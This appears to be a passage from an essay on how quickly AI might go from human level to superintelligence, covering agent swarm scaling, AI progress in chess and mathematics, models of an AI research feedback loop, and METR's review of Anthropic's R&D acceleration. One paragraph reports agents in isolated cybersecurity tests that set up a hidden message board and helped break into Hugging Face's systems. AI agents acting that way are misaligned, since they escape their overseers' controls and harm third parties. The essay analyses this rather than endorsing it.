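| 1 | 33.89% |
| 128 | 50.94% |
| 1,024 | 55.06% |

More than a thousand agents worked together productively, which the 2025 studies gave little reason to expect. But each doubling of the group added less as the group grew, an average of 2.4 percentage points between one agent and 128, and 1.4 points between 128 and 1,024. The largest group still failed almost half the tests. Software is also unusually suited to large groups of agents, because they can work on separate parts of a program and run tests to check their work.

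The philosopher Toby Ord has tried to measure how quickly the returns diminish. According to the AI research newsletter *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), he compared a swarm of agents working on a task in parallel with a single agent that thinks for longer. A swarm of four needed about twice as many tokens in total to match the single agent. Each member wrote about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time.

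More generally, $n$ agents perform about as well as one agent that writes $n^{\lambda}$ times as many tokens, where $\lambda$ (lambda) measures how well the group scales. If $\lambda$ were 1, ten agents would match one agent that writes ten times as many tokens. *Organizing Intelligence* reports that Ord's estimates of $\lambda$ range from 0.48 to 0.68, so ten agents match one that writes only about three to five times as many. Economists have found similar losses in human research, where people duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way.

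This may underestimate swarms on very long tasks. Ord points out that measurements of how a single agent improves with more thinking usually stop before the agent fills its context window. After that, the agent has to compress its earlier work and would probably gain less from each further token, whereas a swarm can spread the work over many context windows.

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents mostly makes AI faster rather than more intelligent. In the experiments Naam reviews, more agents often solve problems sooner, but the benefit for solving harder problems shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether. Naam therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems, unless the models become much better at dividing them up.

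A possible counterexample is OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and were the subject of a famous open problem. Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay, notes that many people credit this result to a large swarm of agents. But a swarm's success doesn't show that its members cooperated, because each might have been working alone. According to *Organizing Intelligence*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and gives most of the credit to individual agents' ability to work on a problem for a long time. OpenAI's researchers have also found that agents trained as a group easily fall into working independently instead of dividing up the task.

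Large groups of agents can sometimes coordinate without anyone telling them to. *Organizing Intelligence* describes an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents were taking cybersecurity tests that should have kept them apart. They found a shared storage area, turned it into a message board and posted 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the agents organised around shared false beliefs about how the test was scored, and neglected the tasks they were supposed to do.

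Coordination may improve quickly because developers can train it like other skills. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that he had expected people to spend a long time working out how to organise agents, much as they design companies. He now thinks he was wrong, and that organising work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do". If so, coordination is one of AI's skills, like mathematics and writing, and could turn out to be the weakest.

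### When are numbers and speed enough?

Some problems need no coordination at all. If each copy has a probability $p$ of solving a problem, and the copies try independently, the probability that at least one of $n$ copies succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose each copy of an AI system has a one in 100,000 chance of proving a theorem. With 580,000 copies, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one succeeds. If the proofs are written in Lean, a computer can then pick out a correct one. The group would be superhuman at proving theorems even though no single copy is.

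The same method fails if the problem is too far beyond each copy. If each copy had a one in a trillion chance of solving it, 580,000 copies together would have less than a one in a million chance. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts aren't independent and the formula overestimates their chance of success. And for work that is hard to check, such as a business strategy, it may be impossible to pick out the best of the 580,000 attempts.

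Many projects can't be split into separate attempts, because later steps depend on earlier ones. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates such projects as networks of steps, in which an agent can start a step only when all the steps that step depends on are complete. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps that take a day each, and the longest chain of dependent steps is 100. One agent would need 1,000 days. Ten agents might finish in 100 days, and no number of agents could finish sooner.

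Making agents faster can help where adding more agents can't. If each agent worked ten times as fast, ten agents could finish the same project in ten days. A developer with enough computing power to run 580,000 copies at 10 tokens a second could in principle run 5,800 copies at 1,000 tokens a second instead, if its chips could generate text that quickly for each copy. The smaller, faster group would be much better for a project with long chains of steps. But faster thinking doesn't shorten the time spent waiting for something else, such as a laboratory experiment.

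Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than before. They find it hard to deny that this would be a step from AGI to ASI, even if no individual system had become more intelligent.

Ord's results allow a rough check of this against their bar. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 for both people and AI. Then 10,000 experts are worth 100 times as much as one expert, so they do in ten years what one expert would do in 1,000. If each of the 580,000 copies works as well and as fast as an expert, together they are worth about 760 times as much as one expert. Working day and night, they would match the human experts' ten years of work in a little under four months, instead of the two weeks that simply counting hours suggested. The bar allows about a year, so the copies would pass.

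They would pass only narrowly, though. If $\lambda$ were 0.5 for people but only 0.4 for AI, the copies would need nearly 14 months and would narrowly fail. Measurements on groups far smaller than 580,000 can't show which figure is right. Beating tens of thousands of experts, as the full definition requires, would also take longer than beating 10,000.

The calculation depends even more on its assumption that every copy is as good as an expert. The AGI at the start of Genewein and colleagues' gap only has to match the median person at most tasks, and half a million median people would not replace a field of mathematicians, however quickly they worked. The first AGI will be much better than that at some subjects, and in those subjects a large number of fast copies might reach the bar within months. But superintelligence has to cover virtually all tasks. If every copy were bad at judging which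 experiments were worth doing, adding copies would mostly produce more bad experiments, and the gap would last until developers fixed that weakness or brought in a different system or a person without it.

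## How long has AI taken to go from human level to superhuman at single skills?

If the first human-level AI still has to improve before it counts as superintelligent, AI's past progress at single skills gives some idea of how long that might take. Chess programs took about half a century to go from beginner to champion. In mathematics, AI took about a year to go from results that a good specialist could have matched to a proof that mathematicians had sought since 1859.

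### The village idiot and Einstein

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned about superintelligence, made a well-known argument that AI could pass quickly from human level to superhuman in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He writes that people deal socially only with other people, so intelligence seems to them to range from "village idiot" to Einstein. He calls this view parochial and draws a much longer scale, on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the low end.

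This picture suggests that AI will spend very little time near human level. If AI moves along the line at a fairly steady pace, it will take a long time to get from the mouse to the village idiot and then pass Einstein almost at once. Biology partly supports this picture, since the village idiot and Einstein have brains with the same parts.

But the line has no units. Judged by the physics papers they could write, the chimpanzee and the village idiot are level at zero and Einstein is a long way off. On many tasks that people can measure, the human range is also very wide. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results. If a player's rating is $D$ points below the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

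$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}}$$

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives Elo ratings of about 800 for a beginner, 1500 for an average player and 2200 for a professional. The highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Under the Elo formula, a beginner would score about one point against Carlsen in 160,000 games. Nobody has tested the formula on such a mismatch, but the range of human skill is clearly not tiny.

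Yudkowsky could reply that practice and small advantages add up, so people with nearly identical brains can get enormously different results. That may well be true, but it weakens the prediction about speed, because AI has to cross the range of human results to outperform people, however similar their brains are.

### Chess, draughts, Go and image recognition

AI Impacts looked up how long AI took to cross the human range at several skills. For chess, it counts from 1957, when a program was rated around 800, to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902. The best human at the time, Garry Kasparov, was rated 2851. The start date is uncertain because it comes from a graph in a 1999 book that gives no source for the early ratings.

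AI Impacts doesn't end the measured period at Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't prove that a player is stronger overall. The 2006 ratings are also for programs running on ordinary computers, without special chips like Deep Blue's.

The table adds results from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and AI Impacts' one-line result for image recognition (2020). The draughts dates cover Arthur Samuel's early programs, 1994, when the program Chinook became world champion, and 2007, when its developers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

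| Skill | Crossing the human range | Further progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 49 years, beginner to best human (1957–2006) | At least 14 years (2006–2020) |
| Draughts | About 40 years, beginner to champion (1950s–1994) | 13 years, until perfect play (1994–2007) |
| Go | More than 30 years, beginner to best human (before 1987–2017) | At least 3 years (2017–2020) |
| Image recognition | 3 years, untrained person to trained person | Not given |

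The last column shows how long programs kept improving after they passed the best humans. For chess and Go, the period ends in 2020 only because AI Impacts published its studies then. The column doesn't show how long programs took to get far ahead of humans, which is what matters if superintelligence is defined as requiring a wide margin.

The best chess program was rated 3558 in July 2020. Programs had gained 656 points in the 14 years since they passed Kasparov, or about 47 a year, compared with about 43 a year in the 49 years before that. The pace barely changed at human level. Programs took so long to cross the human range because it is about 2,000 points wide.

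At 47 rating points a year, a program needs eight or nine years to get 400 points ahead of the best human, who would then expect to score about one point in 11 games. David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, says chess programs became clearly dominant about a decade after Deep Blue. That is somewhat earlier than the ratings suggest, but on either estimate progress did not suddenly speed up when programs reached the champion's level.

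The time AI took to cross the human range in chess is shorter if measured from an average player instead of a beginner. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* follows programs on home computers from 1984, when the best on its list had a rating of 1631, a little above AI Impacts' rating for an average player. By 2005 the best program had passed the human champions. Programs therefore took about 21 years to go from average player to champion, and would take another eight or nine to lead the champion by 400 points. The average player is still too high a starting point to represent the median person, who may not play chess at all.

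In draughts, perfect play leads to a draw, and the best human players already drew most of their games, so no program could ever beat them by much. A superhuman margin in results may be impossible at a skill where people are already close to perfect.

The three years for image recognition cover only the gap in skill between an untrained person and one who has practised sorting the same pictures. That gap is much smaller than the one between a chess beginner and Kasparov, so the three years aren't comparable with the decades for chess.

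### Mathematics, 2024 to 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly six-problem contest for school-age mathematicians. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together scored 28 out of 42. That was one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. People had to translate the problems into formal language for the systems, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

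A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini scored 35, a gold-medal result. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the contestants' time limit. People had given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints beforehand. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported the first perfect scores by AI, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had full marks. The olympiad then stopped being useful for measuring the best models, because they had reached the maximum score of 42.

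AI progress in research mathematics started later but was even faster. In a November 2025 paper, mathematicians reported trying Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result for 23 and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought an expert in the right area might have found any one of the results. AlphaEvolve was therefore working at roughly expert level, but across far more areas than any one expert covers.

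On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős from 1946. Erdős conjectured that, among $n$ points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only barely faster than $n$. The model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. OpenAI had given the model a set of Erdős's problems, and the model found the proof alone, using number theory that few people had expected to matter for geometry. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

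In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems. The model found the arguments, and people worked with it to write them up. The model's computing would have cost about $2,000 in total at OpenAI's prices.

On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds more math results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 results from about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had given the model. About 63% of the 372 are full solutions, and 42% came with complete proofs in Lean. OpenAI had withdrawn three of the results by the time they wrote. Humans were now doing very little of the work. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent.

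The model made no publishable progress on about nine in ten of the problems, so it is far from being able to prove everything it is asked to. But these were major open problems, and a mathematician who solved a handful of them would have had a distinguished career.

Claude needed much more human help with the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, an infinite family of numbers, all lie on one line. In August, an Anthropic employee had asked Claude to try it. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but made progress on the related question of how many of the zeros can be proved to lie on the line. Mathematicians had proved it for at least 41.6% of them, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%.

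About 14 weeks later, Alpöge and Claude had a full proof. They released it on November 20, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day. According to Alpöge's account, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches from a simpler problem and found the right setting to try it. Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge near the end and came up with a key step that Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians.

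According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's dispatch on mathematics and AI, this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, likewise contrasts months of expert guidance with OpenAI's single prompts. The October results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do alone.

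The time AI took to go from human level to superhuman in mathematics depends on the starting point. It took 28 months to get from a silver-medal score to the Riemann proof, and 11 months to get from AlphaEvolve's roughly expert-level results to OpenAI's October release. These figures compare different systems on different tasks, so they are much rougher than chess ratings. Even so, the true figure is unlikely to be anywhere near the eight or nine years that chess programs took to go from the champion's level to a 400-point lead. The proof also came sooner than forecasters expected. Mowshowitz notes that users of the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s as recently as July, and in about 2035 just before the announcement.

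### Driving, forecasting and freelance work

AI has progressed more slowly at driving, and whether it has crossed the human range depends on the measure. Google began the project that became Waymo, its driverless-taxi company, in 2009. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

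Yet on November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused freeway rides nationwide. Almost any human driver would have known to stay behind the patrol cars. A system can be superhuman on average over millions of ordinary miles and still handle some rare situations worse than a learner would.

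The comparison is also with typical drivers, so it doesn't show how the cars would do against the most careful ones. Manheim points out that driverless cars have to obey the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they would still be safer than people at much higher speeds.

Forecasting world events allows a more direct comparison between AI and the best humans. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of prediction. It uses a version of the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. In October 2025 the institute reported 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, and projected from the trend that models would match the superforecasters around the end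 of 2026.

Even if models have since caught up, chance may keep them from getting far ahead, as the ceiling on skill did in draughts. Nobody knows how far below 0.081 the best possible score is.

AI agents are quickly approaching human level at paid freelance work but have not yet reached it. The Remote Labor Index measures how often people judge an AI agent's work on real freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

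Scores on the index rose sixteenfold in 13 months, but they can't do so again in the next 13 because they stop at 100%. For the same reason, the index, like the olympiad, can show when AI reaches human level but not when it gets far beyond it.

### Why some crossings are fast

In mathematics and Go, unlike in freelance design work, a computer can check without a human judge whether an attempt succeeded. A system can therefore learn from its own successes instead of people's, so it isn't limited to human level.

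AlphaProof's training shows how this works for mathematics:

1. A language model translates about a million written problems into Lean.
2. A second network searches for a proof or a disproof of each.
3. Lean checks every step, so a wrong proof can't pass.
4. Training strengthens whatever led to a correct proof, which makes the network better at harder problems.

The program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The result of each game showed which moves worked, and its opponent improved as fast as it did. DeepMind reported in 2017 that AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman play in all three games within 24 hours. AI Impacts puts AlphaZero's chess rating at just under 3500.

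Those 24 hours don't include the decades researchers needed to find the method and build the computers, so they don't measure a gap in the usual sense. But they are a warning that the next gap could be very short. When one training run takes a system from beginner to far beyond the champion, the system is at human level for only an hour or two.

A system that learns by imitating people has a harder time far surpassing them. It can beat any one of them by averaging out their mistakes. If nine doctors each diagnose a disease correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 98% of the time. A model that learned to predict the majority's answer would therefore beat each of them, but it would still be wrong wherever most doctors are wrong.

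Manheim describes how human grading can penalize a system for being better than people. If an AI detects a cancer that no doctor can see on a scan, and the test's answers come from doctors, the AI's correct answer is marked wrong. Somebody could check which patients developed cancer a year later, but Manheim doubts that many people would bother.

But automatic checking doesn't guarantee fast progress. The rules of chess have always determined who won, but programs took 49 years to cross the human range. Samuel's draughts program was learning partly from self-play in the 1950s, four decades before Chinook's title. Early researchers could check results automatically but lacked the necessary computing power and learning methods. By 2024 developers had all three, as well as language models trained on much of the existing mathematics before they began to practise.

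Because of that combination, Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, takes the Riemann proof as a sign of what is coming in other areas. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. This reasoning doesn't cover skills that can't be checked automatically, and most professional work includes some.

### From single skills to general ability

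The skills with a good historical record are mostly games, which makes them an unrepresentative sample. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists studies of chess, Go, draughts, the video game StarCraft and the diagnosis of an eye disease. Games have fixed rules, a clear winner and ratings going back decades, which makes them easy to study and unusually easy for AI to practise. Skills such as managing a team or consoling a friend have no comparable ratings.

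Averages of these crossings are also biased toward the fast ones, because a crossing's length can be measured only once it is over. An average taken in 1995 would have included draughts but not chess, which took another 11 years, or Go, which took another 22. An average taken today likewise leaves out every skill at which AI is still below human level, and those skills are likely to include the slowest.

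Older cases may also make AI progress look slower than it now is. Chess programmers in the 1960s had tiny budgets and computers far weaker than a modern phone, while the companies working on mathematics in 2026 had some of the largest data centres in the world. I'd therefore give mathematics more weight than chess, at least for skills that a computer can check. But mathematics is only one case, and the mathematician's guidance makes it hard to interpret.

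Even if AI goes quickly from human level to superhuman at each skill, the overall gap could also be long if it starts at the level of the median person and AI reaches that level many years later at some skills than at others. If the gap starts only when AI matches the top expert in every field, its length depends on how long AI then takes to get far beyond the experts at the slowest skills. Chess and mathematics are not good guides to that, because the slowest skills will probably be ones where a computer can't check the results.

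## Could AI that does AI research close the gap quickly?

Chess programs improved at about the same pace after passing the world champion as before. They couldn't help write their successors, but a human-level AI could, because AI research is a cognitive task. If each generation of AI made the next one arrive sooner, progress that would take decades at today's pace might take a year or two.

AI research may also be easier to automate than most professional work. An AI with an idea for a better training method can often test it by training a small model and checking the score, without waiting for a human to judge the result. But the cycle of AI improving AI could still peter out, because good ideas get harder to find and testing them uses a lot of computing power.

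### How the feedback loop works

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI progress could speed up dramatically even if nobody built more chips. The speedup would come from software efficiency, which is how much a company's AI can do with a given amount of computing power. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or run them twice as fast. The extra research then raises efficiency again.

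Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research, $r$, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. As *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains, $r$ is 1 if doubling research effort doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

In symbols, if $C$ is cumulative research effort and $S$ is software efficiency, then

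$$S \propto C^{\,r}$$

To double $S$, researchers have to multiply $C$ by $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new work as the one before. If AIs do all the research, they also get through that work twice as fast after each doubling. The time $T$ that each doubling takes, compared with the last, is

$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

At $r=1$ the two effects cancel out and every doubling takes equally long. At $r=2$ each takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, and the whole endless series adds up to a finite time:

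$$T_1\left(1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + \dots\right) = \frac{T_1}{1-2^{-1/2}} \approx 3.4\,T_1$$

Below $r=1$ each doubling takes longer than the last. The table shows how much this matters if the first doubling takes six months.

| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to become 32 times as efficient | Time to become 1,024 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 15.5 years | About 510 years |
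| 1 | The same | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2 years | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |

At $r=2$, the formula gives infinite efficiency within 21 months, which is impossible. Any task needs some minimum amount of computing, so $r$ would have to fall as software approached that limit. The formula also leaves out the time needed to train a new model with the improved methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added training time to the AI Futures Project's model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and very fast takeoffs became less likely.

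A thousandfold gain in efficiency could let a company run a thousand times as many copies of a human-level AI, or a smaller number of much more capable systems. The value of $r$ doesn't determine how far above human level those systems would be.

### How large is r?

Nobody knows whether $r$ is above or below 1. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought have used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. If $r$ is 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, so the loop slows sharply almost at once. If it is 3.6, each doubling takes about 0.6 times as long as the last.

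Estimating $r$ requires records of how much research people did and how much software improved as a result, and both are hard to measure. One estimate for language models used the number of published papers on language processing as a stand-in for the number of researchers. But that count leaves out research in other areas of AI, which language models also benefited from. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates returns for several kinds of software, including chess programs, and notes that frequent measurements of software progress are rare.

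One reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a forecast from Forethought, objected that its formal presentation could make crude guesses look like evidence. The objection is fair for any forecast that depends heavily on $r$, because the existing data are consistent with both a loop that takes two years and one that takes centuries.

Even a good measurement of $r$ might not hold for AI researchers. Past values come from research by people, and AIs might run into diminishing returns sooner or later than people did.

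### Do experiments limit the speed of research?

AI researchers use much of their computing power for experiments. A company can make as many copies of an AI researcher as it likes, but doing so doesn't give it more chips for testing ideas.

A simple economic model shows what difference this makes. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, research labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $E$ matter equally:

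$$\text{research progress} \propto \sqrt{L \times E}$$

A hundred times as much labour then gives only ten times as much progress. If the number of chips stays fixed and every experiment needs as much compute as before, doubling software efficiency doubles $L$ but raises research progress only by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Each doubling takes $2^{1/r-1/2}$ times as long as the last, so the loop speeds up only if $r$ is above 2. With Forethought's central value of 1.2 for $r$, each doubling would take 26% longer than the one before.

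Eth and Davidson reply that experiments would need less compute. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and full training runs more efficient. If every doubling of software efficiency also let researchers run twice as many experiments on the same chips, $L$ and $E$ would double together. The loop would then speed up at any $r$ above 1, as in the original formula.

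The disagreement is largely about whether tests on small models reliably predict what will work in large ones. If they do, experiments that need less computing power solve most of the problem. Such experiments help much less if some ideas prove useful only in models close to the size of the largest, because developers keep making the largest models bigger.

The limit could also be stricter than the square-root formula implies. If half the time on a research project goes to thinking and half to waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thinkers would finish it only twice as fast.

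### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence on whether the loop has started. METR is a nonprofit that tests leading AI models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though the companies give it free use of their models.

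METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also showed them its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work and its forecasts for a future model. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff did not have free access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

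METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what a good answer looks like.

The main public measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

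Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with the model Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. In Mowshowitz's view, adding Anthropic's internal models rules out this interpretation. It also raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Models also score close to the maximum on many of the tests, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

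METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speedup in late 2025.

One such factor could be better training for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. But the first reasoning models came out in 2024, within METR's baseline period, so their arrival alone can't explain a further doubling after October 2025.

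People still do the most important research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the core of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The formula for $r$ assumes that AIs do all the work, so Anthropic's acceleration is at most an early, partial form of the loop.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR writes that the company removed a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

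Those redactions removed important evidence about the feedback loop. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see how METR dealt with a possible shortage of computing power for experiments. Anthropic also removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

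METR disclosed two other limits on its work. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

Some evidence suggests that METR didn't simply accept a flattering number from Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

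The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

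If the pace of progress doubled once and then stayed there, the gap would only halve. At twice the pace, chess programs would have needed about four years, rather than eight or nine, to get 400 points ahead of the champion. The gap shrinks to months only if the acceleration keeps compounding, and one year's figure isn't enough to tell whether it will.

### From a doubled pace to a superhuman AI researcher

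Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project used it to forecast a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. SAR is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters estimate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The arithmetic is consistent with treating 80% of one doubling as due to AI:

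$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$$

Lifland and colleagues stress that this effect is far bigger than that of making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Cotra explains why, starting from METR's doubling of overall progress.

AI can speed up the search for better algorithms, but overall progress also comes from using more computing power to train models. If algorithms and training compute had each accounted for half of past progress, and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress would have to become three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. If algorithms had accounted for two thirds, it would have to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for this multiplier. The lower end fits better if algorithms accounted for nearly all of past progress.

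Labour, in turn, is only one input to better algorithms. Under the square-root formula, with experimental compute on its usual trend, labour has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or about 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests the speedup may now need to be about 10 times. She compares this speedup to a researcher who experiences ten days for every day that passes outside, which is much more useful than ten researchers who must divide the work.

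In informal polls on the company's chat system, Anthropic's staff reported almost exactly that, estimating a speedup of about 12 times from the latest internal models.

Lifland and colleagues then forecast SAR in several ways, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing which experiments to run.

| Method | Arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
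| Extend the growth in staff's reported speedups | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop, if software alone is enough to sustain it | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold acceleration now | February 2027 |

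The dates agree more closely than the evidence warrants. Most of the methods rely on data about Anthropic, and several use the same staff reports or METR's estimate of the current pace. If those are too high, the forecasts that use them will all be too early.

The February 2027 date is also questionable because it depends on a small and unusual set of the possible futures generated by the AI Futures Project's model. The method discards every future in which AI is not yet speeding up progress by 1.7 times. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the group's model put the chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. After this poor prediction, Lifland and colleagues looked for what was wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion. The date moves later if the futures must also match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May.

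### The case that AI explains less of the acceleration

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as an explanation for the acceleration, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, now thinks the faster growth in computing power for experiments explains about as much of the acceleration as AI's help does.

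Tadepalli argues partly that a company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has an incentive to give them more chips, because they have more ideas worth testing. Attributing nearly all the acceleration to AI labour means assuming that Anthropic saw huge productivity gains but left experimental compute on its old trend. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

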